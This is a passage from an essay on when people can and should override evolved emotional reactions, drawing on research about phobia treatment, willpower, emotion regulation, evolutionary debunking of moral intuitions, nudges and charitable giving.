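Researchers have tried to change the original memory. In 2010 Daniela Schiller and her colleagues reported that a fear did not come back if they briefly reminded people of it, waited ten minutes, and then presented the frightening signal repeatedly without a shock. They thought the reminder had made the memory open to change for a few hours. But when Anastasia Chalkia and her colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020, the reminder made no lasting difference.

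If exposure works by teaching people that something is safe, as the new-learning account holds, then people who learn this readily in a laboratory should benefit most from therapy. But in *Long term exposure therapy outcome in phobia*, none of the laboratory measures of this kind of learning predicted who would be less afraid of spiders after a year. The measures may have been too crude, since fear of a mild shock in a laboratory has little in common with a lifelong fear.

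### Whether ancestral fears are harder to lose

In 1971 the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that people are biologically prepared to fear things that threatened their ancestors, and so learn these fears quickly and lose them slowly. Arne Öhman and his colleagues tested this in Sweden by giving people mild electric shocks while they looked at pictures. After the shocks stopped, people kept sweating slightly at the snakes and spiders for longer than at the flowers and mushrooms.

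In 1977 Kenneth Hugdahl and Öhman told people who had been given shocks that there would be no more. Those who had seen harmless things such as flowers stopped reacting almost at once, while those who had seen snakes or spiders kept reacting. Darwin had likewise reacted even though he knew he was safe. But when Fredrik Åhs and his colleagues reviewed the wider research in 2018, they found little support for the idea that fears of snakes and spiders are especially slow to fade.

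Such fears also don't seem to resist treatment. *Psychological approaches in the treatment of specific phobias* found that the benefits did not depend on the type of phobia, contrary to its hypothesis. Odgers and colleagues found differences between types, but a type that improved more on one measure could improve less on another.

These comparisons can't completely settle the matter, because hardly any common phobia is purely modern. A fear of flying may be a fear of heights or enclosed spaces, and a fear of dentists may be a fear of pain. Researchers can say only that fears of ancient dangers respond well to treatment, and that nobody has found a group of newer fears that clearly responds better.

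Patients can even lose a fear by facing something they know isn't there. *Innovative virtual reality exposure therapy for anxiety and posttraumatic stress disorder* combined 11 studies of phobias and found an average effect size of 0.98, although results varied a lot between studies. A patient in a headset is afraid of the drop at her feet even though she knows it is only a picture, but she becomes less afraid if she stands at the edge for long enough.

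### Willpower

Many people think of self-control as a strength that they can use up. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and his colleagues left hungry students in a room that smelled of fresh biscuits. Some could eat the biscuits and chocolates on the table, while others had to eat radishes. The students then worked on a puzzle that had no solution. Those who had eaten radishes gave up after about 8 minutes, and those who had eaten sweets after about 19. Baumeister concluded that resisting the sweets had used up some of the students' willpower, an effect he called ego depletion.

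By 2010, nearly 200 published experiments seemed to support Roy Baumeister's theory that using self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next. The average effect size was about 0.6. In 2016, 23 laboratories that had tested 2,141 people with an agreed procedure reported an effect of 0.04. Baumeister objected that the first task, spotting the letter e in certain words, didn't require much self-control. Kathleen Vohs, who had worked with him on the theory, led another study with different tasks in 36 laboratories. Among its 3,531 participants, the effect was 0.06.

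A replication in 12 other laboratories did find a small effect, of about 0.1. So using self-control for a few minutes has little or no effect on self-control in the next few minutes. People may still lose their tempers more easily at the end of a fourteen-hour shift, but none of these experiments tested that.

If willpower doesn't run out with use, perhaps training can strengthen it. In *Cognitive control training with domain-general response inhibition does not change children's brains*, Ganesan, Thompson and colleagues (2024) tested this with 235 children aged 6 to 13. For eight weeks, half played computer games in which they had to respond quickly but stop when a signal appeared. The others played the same games but practised only responding quickly.

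The children who practised stopping got better at it, succeeding on a similar test 62 per cent of the time after training, up from 56 per cent. Some of the improvement remained a year later. But they were no better than the other children at waiting for a larger reward, did no better at school, and showed no benefit in mental health, reasoning or creativity. Brain scans showed no difference in structure or activity.

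Part of the improvement may have come from the trained children slowing down. They took about 60 milliseconds longer to respond when there was no signal to stop, which gave them more time to notice one. Before the training, children with better self-control had done slightly better at school and been more willing to wait for rewards, as other researchers have often found. The trial is good evidence that practice at stopping does not improve school performance or willingness to wait, though a different kind of training might.

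General mental control is only weakly related to controlling emotions. Schulze, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive control and emotion regulation*, found that people who were better at tasks like stopping a response also reappraised more often and more effectively, and worried less. But every correlation was below 0.15, so mental control accounted for at most about 2 per cent of the differences between people in reappraisal and worry.

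### Avoiding temptation

People with good self-control may have fewer temptations to resist, rather than being unusually good at resisting them. For a study published in 2012, Wilhelm Hofmann and his colleagues had 205 adults in Germany carry devices that prompted them several times a day to report their desires. Those who scored highest on a self-control questionnaire reported fewer desires that conflicted with their goals, and spent less effort resisting them.

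In 2017 Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht reported similar results from 159 students in Canada. Students who faced fewer temptations during one week had made more progress towards their goals by the end of term, but those who put more effort into resisting temptation had not.

There is evidence that avoiding temptation helps people meet their goals, though some people may have less to avoid because they want fewer things that are bad for them. Angela Duckworth, Gross and their colleagues told some students to remove temptations before they studied, for instance by putting their phones out of sight, and told others to resist temptation when it came. After a week, the students who had removed temptations reported doing better on their study goals than the others did. The students judged their own progress, so measuring their marks or hours of work would give stronger evidence.

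### What people can overrule

Of the four kinds of override, people are best at staying outwardly calm while the feeling continues, at least for a short time. Reappraisal can weaken the feeling, usually modestly, and probably works better on worry than on rage. Correcting a belief can end some anger but helps much less with phobias.

Planning ahead works well against temptation, but planning to avoid something frightening can prolong the fear. Someone who never keeps biscuits in the house will eat fewer of them. A woman who takes the stairs because she is afraid of the lift will also feel less fear that day, but she never gets the chance to learn that the lift is harmless, so her phobia can last for decades. Planning to ride the lift repeatedly would help her more. In both cases, reasoning comes before the reaction starts, but with the lift, most of the change comes from the rides she has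 chosen to take.

### What control costs

Hiding a feeling takes effort and can be stressful for other people. In 2003 Emily Butler and her colleagues had pairs of women who didn't know each other watch an upsetting film and then talk about it. When one woman hid her feelings, the conversation went less well and the other woman's blood pressure rose.

Suppression, the habit of hiding one's feelings, may do more harm in some cultures than in others. *Emotion regulation and mental health across cultures* (2025) combined 249 articles on 150,474 people. The link between suppression and poor mental health was stronger in competitive cultures, in cultures that encourage people to enjoy themselves freely, and among the young. These are correlations, and the link may arise partly because unhappy people have more negative feelings to hide.

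Reappraisal has a different drawback, because a person who feels better about a bad situation has less reason to change it. Allison Troy and her colleagues found in 2013 that people who were good at reappraisal were less depressed when they couldn't control the source of their stress, but more depressed when they could. Someone whose boss keeps giving her other people's work may see it as a chance to learn when she ought to complain.

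After the 2016 American election, Brett Ford and her colleagues studied people who had voted for Hillary Clinton. Those who reinterpreted the result more positively felt less upset, but were also less inclined to take political action such as protesting or volunteering. Whether that is a loss depends partly on one's politics, but by their own standards these voters gave up some political influence to feel better.

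Calming down doesn't always make people less willing to act. In the pandemic trial, people who reappraised were just as likely as the others to say that they would stay at home and wash their hands, though the researchers didn't check whether they did. To avoid making people less willing to take such precautions, the researchers told them before teaching them to reappraise that fear, anger and sadness are sometimes helpful, and let them decide when theirs were not.

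## When to trust an evolved reaction

Knowing that fear evolved doesn't help people much to decide when their fear is useful, because useful and harmful fears can have the same evolutionary origin.

A reaction can survive hundreds of thousands of years of natural selection without being wise. Selection kept whatever spread genes in past conditions, including reactions that made people miserable. It can also preserve a poor design. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of the appendix, which easily becomes infected and used to kill people when it did. Smaller appendixes are more likely to become infected, so people may still have the organ because each small step towards losing it would have raised that risk.

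An evolved reaction can be very old and still be useful. Pain evolved long before the Stone Age, but it still protects people because fire and falls are as dangerous as ever. The few people born unable to feel pain often burn themselves or walk on broken bones without noticing.

As with any claim of mismatch, people have to check whether the condition that made a reaction useful still holds and whether the reaction now does harm.

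### Why people have not already evolved to be better

Bostrom and Sandberg wrote about drugs and other ways of enhancing people, but their method works for any plan to change a reaction. They first ask why, if the change would be an improvement, people haven't already evolved that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. They compare natural selection to a great engineer and look for reasons an amateur might still improve on the engineer's work.

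One possible reason is that trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. When food was scarce, a person whose brain used even more might have starved. Someone with plenty of food could easily eat the extra calories, so a drug that increased mental energy by making the brain use more of them might be worth taking.

An evolved reaction can also be worth changing because people want things other than fitness. For example, people quickly get used to good fortune and start wanting more. This tendency may have kept their ancestors striving, but a person who would rather be content has a reason to change it even if it still raises fitness.

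Natural selection may also have been unable to produce the better design, or may not have had time. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. A mutation that raises fitness by 10 per cent takes only 92 generations.

If none of these answers fits, the change probably has a harm we haven't noticed. For example, sleep saves energy, which matters less now that food is plentiful. But sleep also has other functions that scientists poorly understand, so a drug for staying awake could still be harmful.

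Sexual jealousy is a good emotion to test in this way. Suppose a man keeps checking his wife's phone, though she has never given him reason to, and is considering therapy to become less jealous. Natural selection could presumably have produced milder jealousy, since some people are already much less jealous than others. Strong jealousy more likely persisted because mildly jealous people used to leave fewer descendants. Without suspicion, a man might spend years raising another man's children, or a woman might lose her partner's help with hers.

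Contraception and paternity tests have reduced that risk for men. The husband may also care more about a happy marriage than about the small chance that his wife will deceive him. Either would be a good reason to want less jealousy. But jealousy could also help him notice that his wife is unhappy, which he would want to know regardless of how it affected his genes. So he has a good case for reducing his jealousy, but a much weaker one for eliminating it.

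When a reaction has two plausible evolutionary explanations, Bostrom and Sandberg suggest working out what follows from each. A mother with postpartum depression who wants to look after her baby has a reason to seek treatment whether the depression is a side effect of inflammation or an adaptation, so she doesn't need to know which explanation is right.

The forum post *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques* also applies the method to habits of reasoning. For example, if people are better off ignoring sunk costs, why do they find it so hard? Perhaps people who stuck to a failing plan seemed more reliable to their allies. If so, someone who abandons projects as soon as they stop being worthwhile may lose colleagues' trust, which a classroom test would not show.

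The method's weakness is that such explanations are easy to invent. Modern life differs from the past in so many ways that anyone who wants to change a reaction can probably think of a trade-off that has shifted. Bostrom and Sandberg accept that a good explanation removes only one reason for caution, and that people still need trials to learn whether a treatment works.

### Learning when to trust a feeling

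People also adjust their reactions through experience. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting bad intuitions, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied experts with good ones. Although they expected to disagree, they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that an intuition should be trusted only when the situation contains regular patterns and the person has had a chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

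Klein and his colleagues found that experienced fire commanders rarely compare options. A commander recognises the type of fire, thinks of one plan, imagines carrying it out and changes it only if he sees a problem. Burning buildings usually show some signs before they collapse, and a commander who misreads a fire finds out within minutes. After ten years of such feedback, he has good reason to get his crew out of a house that feels wrong, even if he can't say why.

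Long-range political forecasters don't have these advantages. Philip Tetlock followed experts' predictions for years and found that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible because small accidents can change history, such as whether Hitler, Stalin and Mao were born boys or girls. "Impossible" may be too strong for political forecasting in general. In later tournaments, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers found people who forecast consistently better than others, but mostly on questions that events would settle within about a year. Those questions also gave the forecasters regular feedback.

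Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor often felt that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He was usually right, because he was spreading the disease himself by examining each patient's tongue with unwashed hands.

Feeling confident in a reaction is not strong evidence that it is right. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he understood each of them. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Even experts can be overconfident when a problem differs slightly from the ones they know. A fire commander with long experience of house fires may misjudge a fire in a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding.

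Kahneman and Klein were writing about learned skills, but evolved reactions also depend on regular patterns. Their feedback came from natural selection, which favoured reactions that led to more descendants. Most people now care about other results, so personal experience is often a better check. Parents soon find out whether they have understood why a baby is crying. A manager who takes an instant dislike to applicants never learns how well the ones he rejected would have done. The woman with the phone may feel that everyone reading the exchange thinks less of her for not replying, but she cannot find out whether they do.

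### Concern for distant strangers

Moral reactions are harder to check because no later event can simply show that a moral judgement was wrong. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene argues that people should therefore be wary of their moral instincts about new kinds of problem. He thinks it would be a miracle if instincts gave good answers to problems that neither evolution nor culture nor personal experience had prepared them for.

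Helping people on another continent is one such problem. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine passing a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that they should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argued that they should make a similar sacrifice for a child starving abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. Most people feel much less obliged to help the distant child. Singer later suggested that this difference evolved because, for most of human history, people lived in small groups and could help only those nearby.

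Greene and Jay Musen tested the effect of distance by asking people to imagine that a typhoon had hit a poor country. When people imagined being there, 68 per cent said they had an obligation to help. When they imagined being at home and seeing the same scenes through a friend's phone, only 34 per cent did.

Philosophers call it debunking when someone tries to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. A debunking argument about distant strangers might go like this:

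1. People feel that distant strangers matter less because natural selection favoured concern for those nearby, who were often relatives or could return a favour.
2. Natural selection would have produced this feeling whether or not distant strangers really matter less.
3. If a belief rests only on a feeling that people would have had whether or not the belief was true, they are not justified in holding it.
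4. People have no other good reason to believe that distant strangers matter less.
5. So they are not justified in believing it.

This conclusion is weaker than Singer's because it removes a reason for thinking that distant strangers matter less, but doesn't show that they matter just as much. Singer's argument starts from the feeling that one must save the child in the pond, and natural selection probably explains that feeling too. Someone could distrust both that feeling and the feeling that distant strangers matter less, and conclude that they owe nothing to the child or the strangers.

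The evidence for the first premise is also mixed. Some experiments have found that people give less to those further away, but others have found no effect. The evidence that people favour their own group is better. In a replication with 1,403 Americans, *Factors impacting effective altruism* (Chan and Feldman, 2025) found that people clearly preferred giving to their own group (effect size 0.52). Since distant people are usually foreigners, some of what looks like a reaction to distance may be a reaction to nationality.

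In 2009 the philosopher Selim Berker made a more basic objection to Greene's work on dilemmas in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by killing one. Most people would divert the trolley with a switch but wouldn't push a man in front of it, and Greene argued that the second judgement comes from an emotional reaction to things that don't matter morally. Berker replied that no brain scan or evolutionary history can show what matters morally, so Greene had to assume it, and his conclusion depended entirely on that assumption.

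His objection applies to distance too. Natural selection also explains why parents care more about their own children than about other people's, but hardly anyone concludes that they shouldn't. If people are more willing to give up their partiality towards people nearby, it must be because they already think distance matters less than parenthood. They could have reached that view without knowing anything about evolution.

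Greene accepts that he needs a moral assumption, but says it can be one that almost everyone shares. For example, an experiment might show that a judge gives black defendants longer sentences for the same crimes. Most people agree that race shouldn't affect a sentence, but the judge needed the experiment to learn that it did. This is a good reply, though it supports the use of experiments on what influences people now more than the use of theories about why those influences evolved. The judge would have the same reason to change whether the bias was inherited or learned.

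Guy Kahane argued in 2011 that evolutionary debunking is hard to limit to particular beliefs. If an evolutionary origin discredits the feeling that strangers matter less, it should also discredit the belief that pain is bad, because animals that minded pain left more descendants whether or not pain was really bad. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek replied that impartial concern for everyone is different, since natural selection would have worked against it. But impartial concern about suffering is little use without the belief that suffering is bad.

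Sharon Street had used a similar argument in 2006 against the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone values. If natural selection shaped people's values without regard to such truths, a match between the two would be an extraordinary coincidence. Defenders could reply that selection favoured people who grasped moral truths, but a simpler explanation is that people who valued their children's survival left more children. Street thinks that things still matter, but that what is valuable for people depends on what they already value.

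On Street's view, a person can still criticise a moral reaction by showing that it conflicts with other things they care about. They can do this even if they believe in independent moral truths, and they don't have to show how the reaction evolved. For example, someone who thinks a child's life matters equally wherever the child was born has a reason to discount their weaker feelings about distant children. Evolution alone doesn't give a person who disagrees a reason to change their mind.

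### Choosing a remedy

When people decide not to trust a reaction, thinking harder is a good remedy if they are missing a fact or have never questioned an assumption. But people who think alone often find more reasons for what they already feel, and the principles they endorse don't always change what they do. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman combined studies of how a charity's effectiveness affects giving. People who thought a charity was more effective gave more (a correlation of 0.42), but when researchers changed how effective the charity seemed, giving hardly changed (0.03). Perhaps people mostly come to think a charity is effective because they already like it.

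Following a rule fixed in advance has a better record, at least for predictions. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used personality tests to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out a formula that imitated how they had weighed the scores, then tested it on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. They used only what the clinicians already used but, unlike the clinicians, always gave the same answer for the same scores.

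William Grove and his colleagues compared formulas with experts in 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 and the experts in eight, with little difference in the rest. Kahneman and Klein point out that a formula needs plenty of similar past cases and a measurable outcome, and that it can go out of date. An employer can build one for hiring, but nobody has the data to build one for choosing a husband. A simple personal rule, such as never replying to an insult on the same day, needs no data, but nobody has tested whether it is a good rule for every insult.

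Other people can often point out a mistake that the person making it can't see, unless they share the same bias or are afraid to speak. Klein's "premortem" is meant to reduce that fear. Before starting a project, team members imagine that it has failed disastrously, and each spends two minutes writing down why. They can doubt the plan without seeming disloyal because the leader has asked everyone to explain its failure.

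The remaining remedy is to change the environment. In *Nudging evolutionary mismatched behaviors*, Van Vugt, De Vries and Li (2020) prefer to address mismatches with nudges, which make a better option easier or more attractive without removing the others. Waiting for natural selection would be far too slow. Many countries have banned smoking in public places, but few people would accept bans on everything that tempts them.

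Van Vugt and colleagues think nudges should work with evolved preferences. People dislike unnecessary physical effort, so an architect can put the lifts at the back of a building and the stairs at the front. People respond more to what they can see than to a forecast for 2050, so an energy company can send them a heat map showing heat escaping through their own roof. People also copy one another, so a hotel can tell guests that most others reuse their towels. In an experiment they cite, this message persuaded more guests to reuse towels than an appeal to protect the environment did.

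Changing what happens if people do nothing is one of the best-known nudges. In an online experiment from 2003, 42 per cent of people agreed to become organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82 per cent when they had to opt out. But when Adam Arshad and his colleagues compared actual rates of donation after death in 35 countries in 2019, they found no clear difference between opt-in and opt-out systems. Automatic pension saving also achieves less than early studies suggested. James Choi and his colleagues calculated in 2024 that it raises saving by only about 0.6 per cent of income in the long run, partly because many people withdraw the money when they change jobs.

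A 2022 review of more than 200 studies of nudges reported an average effect size of 0.43. Maximilian Maier and his colleagues then adjusted for the disappointing results they estimated had gone unpublished, and the average fell to 0.04. Some kinds of nudge may still work well, since an average can hide large differences. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of missing results by collecting all 126 trials run by two American organisations that design nudges for governments. On average, these nudges increased the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. Sending a better letter to a million people may be worth it for 14,000 extra responses, but a nudge of this size is unlikely to help one person much in changing a habit.

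Nudges that rely on copying others have had especially mixed results. *Social Norms and Charitable Giving* (2026) combined 113 samples, totalling 100,469 people, and found a correlation of 0.18 between social norms and giving, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in how much people give. But a review of replications led by René Bekkers found that telling people what most others give had much weaker effects than in the original studies, or none (reported by Lake, 2026, in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*).

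Such a nudge can even backfire. Henkel, Oslislo and Schwerter (2026), in *Cues, Attention, and Charitable Giving*, found that an appeal mentioning fellow donors reduced giving by 33 per cent in an experiment with 105,000 people. They think the appeal reminded people of needs close to home when the money was for people abroad. An evolutionary account of why people copy each other would not have predicted this, so designers should test a nudge before relying on it.

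### A photograph of one child

Suppose a man opens a letter from a charity and sees a photograph of a hungry seven-year-old girl. He has £50 to give away and wants it to help as many children as possible, but he now badly wants to send it to her.

Charities have long believed that one child moves people more than a million children do. In 1987 Americans sent more than $700,000 to help "Baby Jessica", who had fallen into a well in Texas. Psychologists use the term "identifiable victim effect" for the tendency to give more to a particular person than to people described by statistics.

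*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) tested whether learning about the bias toward identifiable victims changes how much people give. The researchers paid 121 people $5 each for a survey, then invited them to give some of it to a charity for hungry children in Africa. People who saw a photograph and description of one girl gave $2.83 on average, while those who read statistics gave $1.17. Among people who first read a short explanation of this effect, the averages were $1.36 for the girl and $1.26 for the statistics. Learning about the bias made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to the girl.

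This seemed to be a case in which reasoning corrected an inconsistency and left everyone except the donors worse off. But the result has not held up well. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and giving. Maier and his colleagues later reanalysed those results, allowing for unpublished studies, and put the figure at 0.002. They also repeated the experiment by Small and colleagues and found no sign of the effect. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists theirs as the only attempt and as a failure. Seeing one victim rather than statistics explained at most about 0.3 per cent of the differences in people's giving. If there is little or no effect, the original study is also poor evidence that teaching people about it makes them give less.

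A photograph may still change how people feel. In experiments described in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, adding a child's picture made people more emotional but not more willing to donate. So the man may be right that the girl's face moved him, but wrong to assume he would have given nothing if the charity had sent a table of figures. These results are averages, so they don't show what he in particular would have done.

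He can still ask whether his sympathy is a good guide to where the money should go. For most of human history, someone who saw a suffering child could help that child directly. Now he is looking at a picture that a charity chose, and his £50 may not go to the girl in it. His reaction evolved under different conditions, and following it could work against his own aim of helping as many children as possible. Suppose this charity spends £50 for each child it helps and another spends £10 to do as much good for each. If he gives to the first, he helps one child instead of five.

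Bostrom and Sandberg's question gives him no strong reason to defer to the feeling. Discussing a drug that would make people more compassionate, they suggest that extra compassion used to lower fitness because people would have spared dangerous enemies and helped others who never repaid them. The man's ancestors also could not help thousands of children overseas. He needn't worry that impartial giving would have left him with fewer descendants, but he would have reason to worry if it left his own children without enough to eat.

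His experience doesn't make his choice of charity trustworthy either. He has probably given to dozens of charities without finding out what his money did, so he has had no chance to learn which appeals deserve it. He can see from the photograph that a child is hungry, but not whether the charity is good at feeding children.

The moral question depends on what he believes. If he thinks the children who aren't in the photograph matter as much as the girl, he has a reason not to base his decision on it. If he thinks he owes her something special because he has seen her face, evolutionary theory can't prove him wrong, but he could ask himself whether he would owe her less if the letter had never reached him.

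A rule fixed in advance suits him better than thinking hard about every letter. He could decide once a year how much to give, compare what different charities achieve, and set up a monthly payment to the best one he finds. He should choose by results and not just by low overheads, because a charity can spend little on administration and still run a useless programme. Chan and Feldman found that donors favour charities with low overheads.

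To decide how much to give, he could use a technique called unit asking, in which people first consider what they would give to help one child and then decide what to give to help a whole group. Unit asking made people willing to give more in the experiments that found no such effect from pictures, and it is one of the few fundraising methods that Lake lists as having replicated. It also lets him draw on his sympathy for one child without choosing the charity because of her photograph.

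He doesn't have to stop feeling sorry for the girl. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* compared ordinary adults with exceptionally altruistic people and with effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with what they give. In both generous groups, people with more empathy donated more to effective causes. These are only correlations, but they give him no reason to think he must care less about one child to help five.
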